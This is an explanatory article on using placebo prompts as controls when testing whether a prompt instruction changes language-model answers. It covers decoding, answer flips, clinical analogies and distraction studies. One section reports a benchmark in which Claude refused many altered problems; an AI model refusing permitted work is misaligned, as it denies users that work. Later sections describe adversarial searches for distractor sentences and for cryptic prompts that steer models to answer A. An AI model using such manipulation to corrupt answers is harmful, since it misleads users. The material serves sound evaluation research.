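# Placebo prompts as controls for testing whether an instruction changes model reasoning

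## Greedy decoding, prompt experiments and placebo controls

A placebo prompt is text that a researcher adds to a language model's input as a control. It matches an instruction in form but lacks the content whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Users and researchers often add short instructions to their questions to get better answers, and a placebo prompt helps them test whether the instruction's meaning contributed to the improvement.

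In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives a model 200 school mathematics problems with known answers, once in each of two conditions. In the bare condition, the prompt contains only the problem and a line on how to format the answer. The other condition adds the sentence "check your reasoning carefully". The model solves 120 problems in the bare condition and 130 with the extra sentence, so accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. The natural reading is that the model checked its reasoning and caught some mistakes.

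That may be right, but more mundane explanations fit the same ten extra correct answers. The prompt got longer, and perhaps any sentence of that length in the same place would have had the same effect. The sentence may have led the model to write a second solution, which can succeed where the first failed even without checking. Or some answers may have changed in no systematic direction, and by chance more went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

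The format of the answers may have changed too. If the model now puts its result on a separate line, the scoring program can find a number that it used to miss in the middle of a paragraph. Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how answers are extracted. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) took one model's output on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer. Measured accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. This is one model on one task, but it suggests that a change in format could account for a gain of five points.

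### Tokens, scores and greedy decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

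Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, here "all". Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Temperature is a number τ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" climbs to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 to 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why "temperature 0" is a common shorthand for it.

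Most everyday systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Experimenters like greedy decoding because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it produces exactly the same string every time if the model and the input text are the same. With sampling, a researcher who asks the same question twice may get two different answers, and then has to separate that variation from the effect of the instruction.

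Any difference that remains under greedy decoding does not necessarily come from what the instruction means. Greedy decoding guarantees the same output only for identical text, and the researcher has changed the text. That change may slightly alter every logit, and where two tokens are as close as "all" and "the", a slight difference is enough to change which one is chosen.

The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Most deployed models also have a system prompt, which the operator places before the user's text to set the model's role and tone. It may be one line telling the model to be helpful and concise, or it may be much longer. Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. So the bare condition, which lacks the instruction under test, can still contain many other instructions, and the researcher has to hold those fixed.

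A prompt may also include worked examples, which can improve results even when their answers are wrong. According to Jurafsky and Martin, worked examples seem to help mainly by showing the model the task and the output format. This suggests that prompt text can help for reasons other than the obvious one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and benchmark accuracy is the share of those questions that the model gets right. Because accuracy is an average, it does not show which questions the model got right.

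### Answer flips

An answer flip is a change in the model's final answer to the same question between two conditions. In the invented experiment, the 200 problems might divide like this:

| | Right with the instruction | Wrong with the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the bare condition | 106 | 14 | 120 |
| Wrong in the bare condition | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

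The ten extra correct answers are the net result of 24 answers that went from wrong to right (G) and 14 that went from right to wrong (L). With N questions, accuracy changes by (G − L)/N, which is 5 percentage points here, while the share of questions that change between right and wrong is (G + L)/N, or 19%. Some of the 56 problems that stay wrong may also move from one wrong answer to another, and these answer flips don't affect accuracy.

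If the added sentence had broken 24 answers instead of 14, accuracy would have stayed at exactly 60%, even though 48 of the 200 answers would have changed between right and wrong. Someone who looked only at the two averages would conclude that the sentence did nothing.

This measure comes from research on compression, which shrinks a model, for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models could match the original's accuracy even though many individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They called these changes flips. Singh later collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. Flips caused by adding a sentence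 to a prompt can be counted the same way, but these figures don't estimate how often they occur, because compression changes the model rather than the input.

Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong, while *Are You Sure?* (2023), which concerns users who challenge a model's answer, counts every change of answer. The wider count suits prompt experiments better, since a move from one wrong answer to another is also a sign that the added text disturbed the output. The share of originally correct answers that become wrong is also useful, and here it is 14 of 120, or about 12%. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a paper on machine-written checks for chip designs, reports this figure separately from the change in accuracy, because accuracy can rise even when a large share of previously correct outputs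 become wrong.

In the table, 38 problems change between right and wrong. If a coin toss decided whether each change was a gain or a loss, the two totals would differ by ten or more about one time in seven. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the same 38 problems change if the researcher repeats the run. The balance between gains and losses may still be an accident of which problems the benchmark contains.

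### Why medicine uses a placebo as well as no treatment

Similarly, a doctor who sees a patient improve after taking a drug can't tell from that alone whether the drug caused the improvement. According to FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the main purpose of a control group is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from those caused by other factors, such as the natural course of the disease or the expectations of patients and observers.

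An untreated group controls for the natural course of an illness, since colds clear up and chronic pain comes and goes. It also controls for regression to the mean. People tend to seek help, and to join trials, when their symptoms are at their worst, so their next measurement is likely to be milder even without treatment. But treated patients differ from untreated ones in more than the drug, because they also swallowed a pill and knew they were being given something. Trials therefore give the comparison group a placebo, which looks identical to the treatment but does not contain the drug.

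According to the FDA, a placebo used with random assignment and blinding (patients and investigators don't know who received which treatment) controls for every influence on the apparent course of the disease except the drug's pharmacological action. These influences include the effect of being in a trial and the subjective side of diagnosis. They also include the effect of patients' hope, but the FDA says that controlling for this is neither the only nor the main benefit of a placebo.

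A trial needs an untreated group as well as a placebo group to measure the effect of the placebo itself. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials, with 2,900 patients in total, that compared active treatment, placebo and no treatment. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, patients on placebo by 0.44 and actively treated patients by 1.01. The active treatments therefore account for a little over half of the improvement in the actively treated patients. The placebo accounts for 0.20, since patients on placebo would have improved by about 0.24 anyway. Krogsbøll and colleagues complain that writers constantly credit the placebo with all the improvement in the placebo group.

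The subtraction assumes that the contributions simply add up, which *Contextual effects*, a guide to measuring such influences, lists among the limitations of three-group designs. Another problem is that untreated patients know they are untreated. *The nocebo effect as a source of bias* argues that their disappointment can worsen symptoms or slow recovery. If so, the untreated group no longer shows the natural course of the illness, and the placebo looks better than it should.

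### From pills to prompts

The bare condition corresponds to no treatment, and the instruction corresponds to the drug. The placebo is a sentence of about the same length, in the same place, that doesn't mention checking or reasoning. Suppose the model solves 120 problems in the bare condition, 128 with the placebo, and 130 with "check your reasoning carefully". Most of the improvement then didn't depend on the instruction's meaning. If the model solved only 120 with the placebo, it would be much less plausible that any extra sentence produces the improvement. That result wouldn't rule out the second-attempt explanation, because a neutral sentence gives the model no reason to solve the problem twice. Ruling it out requires a different comparison, in which the model gets extra attempts but isn't asked to check.

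In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use the language of causal inference to describe every prompt edit as a compound treatment, because whatever the researcher wants to vary must be put into particular words, and those words have effects of their own. They compare a targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase, which they describe as "perhaps like a placebo", and with a fixed sentence on an irrelevant topic.

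What a placebo must leave out depends on a theory of how the treatment works. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* sets out the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's distinction between a treatment's characteristic features and its incidental ones. For the antibiotic amoxicillin, the characteristic feature is the antibiotic formula, while the pill's colour, bulking agent and price are incidental. A placebo lacks the characteristic features that would help with the condition in question. In the example, the request to check would be characteristic, and the sentence's length and position would be incidental. But someone might think the instruction works by getting the model to write longer answers. On that theory, lengthening the answers is part of the treatment, and a placebo that also lengthened them would remove the effect under study from the comparison. The researcher therefore has to decide which features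 are characteristic before choosing the placebo text.

"Placebo" here means only a matched comparison. A patient may feel better because they believe a pill is a drug, but using a placebo prompt doesn't require assuming that a language model expects to benefit from a sentence, and a gain under the prompt is no evidence that it does. Economists already use the word in this looser sense. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) explains that a placebo test in econometrics repeats an analysis on data where the treatment never happened, such as data from a different year, to see whether the method still finds an "effect".

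A placebo pill can also look exactly like the drug, whereas a placebo sentence can match the real instruction in length or tone but is always distinguishable to the model, which processes every token. There is also no sentence equivalent to a pill without active ingredients. Even a content-free sentence, which carries no information or advice relevant to the task, can raise or lower accuracy.

Prompt experiments are in some respects easier to control than clinical trials. Prompting leaves the model's internal parameters unchanged, so a researcher can put the same question to the same model under every condition, which no trial can do with a patient. The results of the bare condition also can't be affected by patients' disappointment at going untreated. However, regression to the mean can still distort the results if the researcher tests an instruction only on questions that the model has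 already got wrong. Changed answers can then only raise accuracy or leave it the same, so even a useless sentence may appear to help.

The same questions arise for procedures with more than one step. In self-correction, a model revises its own earlier answer. A critique is text that assesses an answer and points to supposed faults in it, whether a person, another model or the same model wrote it. Both put more text into the prompt and give the model another attempt, so there are more rival explanations. Researchers have begun to build placebos for this setting too. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) gives small code-writing models feedback on their failed programs and compares it with feedback that has the same template and number of bullet points but omits the facts from running the code.

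## How unrelated text changes a greedy answer

Adding an unrelated sentence to a prompt slightly changes almost every token score. Training may teach the model to give such a sentence very little weight, but the weight is rarely zero. Under greedy decoding, these changes matter only at steps where the top two tokens already had nearly equal scores.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a jacket costs 80 dollars, and a shop takes off 25% and then another 10% of the reduced price. The correct final price is 54 dollars. The model has written "The", and the leading candidates for the next token are "first", with a score of 2.31, and "total", with 2.28. In the bare condition, the model picks "first" and goes on to write that the first discount brings the price to 60 dollars and the second to 54.

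The researcher now adds a sentence about the weather. The score of "first" falls by 0.02 and the score of "total" rises by 0.02, which reverses their order. The model writes "total", and this word becomes part of the context for every later step. A natural continuation is "The total discount is 35%", which leads to a price of 52. The weather sentence only has to change the top-scoring word at one step. After that, the model is continuing its own text, and one word may score well above the others at every remaining step.

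If "first" had started with a score of 4.31, the same push would have changed nothing:

| | Score of "first" | Score of "total" | Token chosen | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin, bare condition | 2.31 | 2.28 | first | 54 |
| Narrow margin, weather sentence added | 2.29 | 2.30 | total | 52 |
| Wide margin, bare condition | 4.31 | 2.28 | first | 54 |
| Wide margin, weather sentence added | 4.29 | 2.30 | first | 54 |

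In general, let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the scores of the leading token and the runner-up, and let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be the amounts by which the added text moves them. The runner-up takes the lead when

$$\delta_b - \delta_a > u_a - u_b$$

Only the difference between the two shifts matters. A sentence that raised both scores by 0.5 would not change the choice. In the example, the difference is 0.04, which exceeds a margin of 0.03 but not one of 2.03.

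Greedy decoding also hides how close the choice was. A margin of 0.03 means that, between these two tokens, the model gives "first" a probability of 50.7% and "total" 49.3%. With random sampling, a researcher would see both solutions within a few runs, but greedy decoding shows only one, so the model appears to strongly favor it.

A change in the chosen token (a token flip) doesn't always change the final answer (an answer flip). If the two nearly tied tokens are "so" and "therefore", both continuations probably reach the same number, and a model that makes a wrong step may still correct it later. But a long answer contains many steps, and each near-tie is another chance for the text to diverge.

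### The same prompt can also give different answers

Greedy decoding is a fixed rule for choosing among scores, so the identical output that Jurafsky and Martin describe is guaranteed only if the computer produces the same scores each time, and often it doesn't. Computers round numbers to a limited precision as they calculate, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The total depends on the order in BF16, a 16-bit number format common for running language models, but not in the 32-bit format FP32. The order of addition can depend on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the hardware processes together.

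Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On the competition problems of AIME'24, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The BF16 figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points.

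The ranking of two candidate words also reversed between runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Two studies support the claim that such reversals depend on the margin. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, fed a small model the same token sequences alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 1,405 steps with a margin below 0.05. When they reran the sequences alone, nothing changed. At the batched rate, if changes were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one.

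*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Switching formats changed 59 of 100 GSM8K outputs from a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The median margin where the outputs diverged was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 diverged at an exact tie. The median margin in matched outputs that stayed the same was 5.9.

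How often a change in the text also changes the final answer depends on the task. Across the six models that Du and colleagues tested, between 49% and 100% of outputs differed somewhere in their text. With Qwen2.5-3B, the answers to 19% of GSM8K problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On a programming benchmark, the same model produced identical text for only 26.2% of problems, but the two versions of its code got the same test result 97.6% of the time. Counting changed texts can therefore greatly overstate how many answers changed.

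Users of a hosted model usually can't see the batch size or the hardware. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question 100 times per condition at temperature 0 and still got inconsistent answers to identical prompts. If they had asked each question only once per condition, they could have mistaken some of that variation for an effect of the prompt.

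A prompt experiment needs to run the bare prompt twice and count how many answers change between the two runs. If 12 of 200 answers change on a plain repeat and 15 change when an unrelated sentence is added, few of those 15 changes can be attributed to the sentence. On a shared service, the repeat should run alongside the other conditions, since server load may change over the day.

Rounding may be a cause even when a repeat run produces no flips. Added text makes the input longer, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that length affects the arithmetic. In one model, batching changed the margin at about 55% of steps when the sequence had 256 tokens and at none when it had 512. An unrelated sentence may therefore change an answer partly by changing the order of some additions. Researchers who run their own models can largely remove this effect by using FP32, which is slower and uses more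 memory.

### Flips caused by meaningless text

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 11,000 text-classification questions at temperature 0. Adding a space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 predictions, but accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. The model is now obsolete, and some of those predictions might also have changed if the same prompt had been run again. But much stronger models have since shown the same combination of many changed predictions and almost no change in accuracy.

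The broadest recent test is by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They placed about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of letters) before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models. They sampled at temperature 1.0, so they measured changes in each question's chance of a correct answer rather than greedy flips. Each question got 20 attempts without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different contexts. If $s_{i0}$ is the chance of answering question $i$ correctly without added text and $s_{ij}$ the chance with context $j$, then

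$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_{ij} - s_{i0}, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

The plain average of the $\Delta_i$ corresponds to gains minus losses in a table of flips, and the instability corresponds to gains plus losses. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of each chance, so some instability would appear even if the pseudo-words had no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing mock "conditions" from the attempts without added text, then subtracted it. The table shows some of their results, all in percentage points except the accuracies. The last column gives the average loss in the tenth of questions with the largest losses.

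| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. The problem is clearest in the GPT-4.1 row, where average accuracy didn't move but the chance of a right answer shifted by an average of 4.3 points per question, counting gains and losses alike. Most questions changed much less. Zhang and colleagues found that the tenth that gained most and the tenth that lost most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. These figures may understate the effect of a single context, because opposite effects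 of different contexts on the same question cancel out in $\Delta_i$.

Ten thousand tokens is much longer than the instructions researchers normally test. But Zhang and colleagues also found instability above the noise with only ten tokens of pseudo-words, slightly longer than the instruction "check your reasoning carefully". Longer contexts generally had larger effects, and they affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens were almost uncorrelated with those caused by 10,000.

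The findings fit the margin account reasonably well. A model's results tended to change more on questions it already answered inconsistently, though the correlation was modest (0.21) once Zhang and colleagues measured inconsistency and change on separate attempts. Inconsistency didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. The results for one model also didn't predict those for another, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. A researcher therefore can't use one list of fragile questions for every model.

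Reasoning models have room to recover from a bad step, and they seem to be more stable, though not immune. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting had a similar effect. Going from medium to high reasoning did not reduce the losses in the worst tenth for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

### Random flips and distraction

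Some of these flips may be chance changes on questions the model could easily get right or wrong. Suppose a model is given one question with many different meaningless additions, and let p be the share of additions that lead to a right answer. If the bare prompt behaves like one more draw from the same pool, a change from right to wrong and a change from wrong to right each have probability p(1 − p). Gains and losses then balance on average, whatever the model's accuracy.

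Distraction is different because the added text lowers p itself, so losses outnumber gains across new wordings and repeat runs. Meaningless text can also raise p. The 8.5-point gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came from random strings of letters, and a researcher who had instead added an instruction of similar length might easily have attributed the gain to the instruction's advice.

The clearest cases of distraction involve text that looks relevant. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school mathematics problems in Bangla, includes a test in which each irrelevant detail contains one number and blends into the story. It reports that two such details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%, and that both models used the details in their reasoning. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues built problems from graphs of logical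 steps to control exactly where the distractors went. The distractors affected both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. In these studies the model has to work out whether a number belongs to the problem, which is harder than ignoring a remark about the weather.

Evidence on irrelevant sentences without such numbers is weaker than its reputation. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) became known for the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". According to the abstract, adding it more than doubles a model's chance of getting a mathematics problem wrong. But the researchers found the sentence by searching for text that causes wrong answers, rather than picking a neutral one. They had GPT-4o repeatedly alter 1,618 problems to try to make DeepSeek V3, a cheaper stand-in for the target model, get them wrong. This worked on 574 problems,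 and about 114 of the altered versions also made the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answer wrongly. The successful attacks yielded three additions that fit any problem: the cat fact, advice about saving 20% of one's earnings, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They then tried the three additions on 225 problems, running each version six times. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. With independent errors, three chances to fail at 1.5% each would give about 4.4% even if the additions had no effect. The errors probably aren't independent, since a model that gets a hard problem wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. That would lower the rate expected by chance, so the additions may have had some real effect.

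The results for single additions are more informative. If they are listed in the same order as the examples, the savings advice multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, the question about 175 by 2.0, and the cat fact by 1.0. The cat fact, the most famous of the three, therefore apparently had no effect on R1's accuracy, though it multiplied errors by 1.24 on a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The question about 175, which was the most harmful, suggested a wrong answer. The starting error rate was 1.5%, or about three problems in 225, so none of these multipliers is precise.

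Rajeev and colleagues also found that R1's responses grew to more than one and a half times their original length in 28% of cases. This comparison needs a repeat run of the original prompt too, because response length can vary even when the prompt stays the same. When Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on AIME'24 problems across different hardware set-ups, the length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

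Other unrelated problems in the context seem to cause trouble more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compared pseudo-words with random tokens, web pages and earlier questions from the same benchmark, and the earlier questions caused the most instability. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on later problems when they had to solve several independent ones in a single context. The same paper applied 13 transformations to the text of AIME problems. The leading models mostly handled these changes, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, while open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. But those transformations disrupt the problem itself, so the results reveal little about the effect of adding a sentence next to an intact problem.

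### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes a serious case that models are much less sensitive to prompts than the literature suggests. Developers train models on instructions in many forms, so it seemed odd that a change of template would hurt their performance. Hua, Tang and colleagues suspected that the scoring made models look more sensitive than they are. Many studies extract the answer with a fixed pattern, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options without letting it write a response. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently.

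To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, using greedy decoding. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model read the written responses and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the ranking of models became much more stable. A different judge model gave nearly the same results, and human graders largely agreed with the judge. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognises equivalent expressions produced similarly stable scores, so the finding doesn't depend on using a language model as judge.

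Scoring can produce effects of this size. Like Singh, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, rescored one model's GSM8K outputs with different extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The limit on response length also affects accuracy. The same model scored 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off its responses on 59.2% of the problems, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. An unrelated sentence that makes responses longer could therefore lower measured accuracy by pushing the final answer past the limit, even if the reasoning is sound.

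Hua and colleagues' argument explains apparent flips in which the model gives the same answer in different words, and it probably accounts for many of the largest swings in accuracy. It can't explain cases where the model reaches a different answer, and their own human grading shows that these occur. For each benchmark, people checked one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness stayed the same across the templates for 73% of the questions overall, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. On the remaining questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and no extraction rule was involved.

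Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, which is a fair reading for average accuracy. A question counts as unstable if its result deviates under just one of the 12 templates, so the remaining 27% is higher than the flip rate between two prompts. Their agreement statistic implies that two randomly chosen templates disagree on at most about 9% of the questions. On 200 questions, that would be up to about 18 flips, nearly twice the ten-answer gain in the example of "check your reasoning carefully". Average accuracy can still vary little, because gains and losses can cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that pattern while using a language model to grade every response, so rigid answer matching is unlikely to explain their results.

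## When prompt text counts as content-free

In the jacket example, a sentence about the weather changed the model's answer even though the weather has nothing to do with discounts. A researcher might have picked that sentence as a placebo because it seemed neutral. "Neutral" can mean unrelated in topic, free of task advice, or inert (having no systematic effect on the measured outcome).

Changing the topic of a text doesn't make it content-free, because it may still contain advice on how to answer. A researcher can judge both topic and advice by reading the text, but looking for keywords isn't enough. "Answer in one word" shares no topic with a mathematics problem, but it instructs the model to skip the working. "You are a clockmaker who inspects every gear twice" is about clocks, but it is also a fairly clear hint to check one's work.

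Reading a piece of prompt text can't establish that it is inert, meaning that it has no effect on the model's output, because that depends on the model, the questions and the measure. With GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, for example, Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-words had no effect on average accuracy but changed some individual answers.

### Unrelated prose and meaningless filler

The control texts in *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) are a good example of text that is unrelated to the task and free of advice but still affects a model's answers. The study tested whether a model can write a description of itself that leads other models to make the same choices it does. The researchers gave ten models 110 preference questions with two options and no right answer, such as whether a headline should carry a rounded figure or the exact one. The controls were 529 words of encyclopedia-style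 prose about ocean currents and a similar length of prose about everyday scenes. Neither text contained opinions or values, and the researchers screened both against the vocabulary of the questions.

They then compared a model's choices under each text with its choices under a generic assistant prompt:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{JSD}(p_i, q_i)$$

$p_i$ and $q_i$ describe how often the model chose each option of question $i$ under the two prompts. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical choices to 1 for completely opposed ones. Repeating the generic prompt gave an average F of 0.979 rather than 1 because the models sampled their answers at temperature 1.0. The ocean text gave 0.954, the everyday scenes 0.943 and the model's own self-description 0.918. Someone who tested only the self-description would have attributed the whole drop from 0.979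 to its content, although unrelated prose produced a drop about half as large. Reading unrelated prose changed the models' probability of choosing a given option by an average of 0.094 per question, compared with 0.044 between two runs of the same baseline.

Part of this effect comes from removing the generic prompt, which Babu and colleagues replaced with each text. Deleting that prompt without replacing it gave 0.960, so its removal could explain most of the ocean text's effect, though it explains less of the effect of the everyday scenes.

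Meaningless text can also affect reasoning scores. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that long runs of symbols such as slashes slightly raised the mathematics accuracy of several models. The size of the gain depended heavily on the length and position of the run. They trace it to small shifts in the model's internal activations, which don't depend on the symbols meaning anything. According to Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, filler text helps some recent frontier models but not others, and the effect also depends on the filler and the task. A row of slashes has almost no content, so researchers can't make a placebo inert just by removing meaning from it.

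### Spurious prompts

Much larger gains appear in work by Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*. They searched for prompts that have nothing to do with a task on the surface but still raise accuracy on it. Their search had four steps:

1. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote 24 candidate system prompts. Its instructions told it to avoid the subject of the benchmark and words such as "correct" or "verify".
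2. A filter rejected any candidate that contained a forbidden word. For mathematics, the list included "arithmetic", "equation", "number" and "calculate".
3. The model under test answered training questions with each surviving prompt. The generator then rewrote the five best prompts into 24 new ones, and this cycle ran three times.
4. The best candidates competed on a separate validation set, and the winner went on to the test questions.

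The models generated all test answers with greedy decoding. On Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.24% over seven benchmarks, while zero-shot chain-of-thought, which asks for step-by-step reasoning without giving worked examples, averaged 59.79%. The advantage was smaller on two of the other three models. On the third and smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, chain-of-thought scored slightly higher, 43.84% to 42.74%.

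Batorski and colleagues support the claim that the prompts are unrelated to the task by comparing numerical representations of each prompt and of the task description. The winning prompts were about as dissimilar to the tasks as random text about restoring a lighthouse lens. This is good evidence that the prompts are off topic, but they are full of advice on how to answer. One tells the model that it sorts four tiles, only one of which fits the empty slot, and that it should be brief, not explain the fit, and finish with the letter of the fitted tile. These instructions paraphrase how to answer a four-option question. A single prompt used for all seven benchmarks, which scored 73.26%, calls for an output filter that removes "all conversational elements, context, and justification". Neither prompt contains anything that the word filter would reject.

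Batorski and colleagues' steering experiments show even more clearly that a model can act on this kind of disguised advice. The researchers searched for prompts that would make a model choose option A whatever the question was. One of the prompts they found describes a cave in which only the first breath makes a visible cloud. Such prompts led Qwen3.5-27B to choose A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct command to pick the first answer. When the researchers replaced most of the words with gibberish, the figure fell to 56.7%. The effect therefore depended at least partly on the words, and the obvious explanation is that the model applied "only the first one counts" to the answer options.

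Gibberish prompts produced about the same accuracy on GPQA as the stories (55.2% and 54.4%). But the gibberish prompts kept a few plain English instructions, such as "No extra text" and "One char", which may be responsible for their effect on accuracy.

A demand for short answers could have mattered a lot, because the software stopped every response after 256 tokens, the same limit that cut off most responses in Verma's test. The chain-of-thought scores look suspiciously low. Qwen3.5-27B got 33% on MATH500 with that prompt, while Shi and colleagues measured 81.3% there for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an older model of similar size. Some of the gap between 73.24% and 59.79% may therefore be a format effect. Prompts selected on one benchmark also tended to do badly on others. With OLMo-3-7B, a prompt chosen on the medical questions of MedQA scored 14.2% on GSM8K, where the prompt chosen for GSM8K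 scored 89.7%. A request for an option letter, which makes no sense for a word problem, would explain a drop that large.

### What selection does to a placebo

Even if the spurious prompts had contained no advice, their scores wouldn't show what unrelated text normally does, because each prompt was the winner from a pool of up to 96 candidates. Batorski and colleagues don't report accuracy for typical unselected candidates or for a bare condition without added text, so nobody can calculate from their results how much an ordinary unrelated prompt changes accuracy.

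An older study shows how far apart typical and selected text can be. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, placed random strings of tokens between a question and its answer, where a prompt would usually have a phrase such as "Answer:" or "Let's think step by step". These are their results for Mistral 7B, a model that is now obsolete:

| Text before the answer | GSM8K | Average of nine classification tasks |
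|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 38.3% ("Let's think step by step") | 69.4% ("Answer:") |
| Random string, unselected | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Best of up to 160 random strings | 47.3% | 75.5% |

On GSM8K, the step-by-step instruction scored half a point higher than the average random string and nine points lower than the best one. On the classification tasks, unselected random strings did worse than "Answer:", but selected ones did better. A researcher could therefore have supported almost any conclusion about the ordinary phrase by choosing which random string to compare it with.

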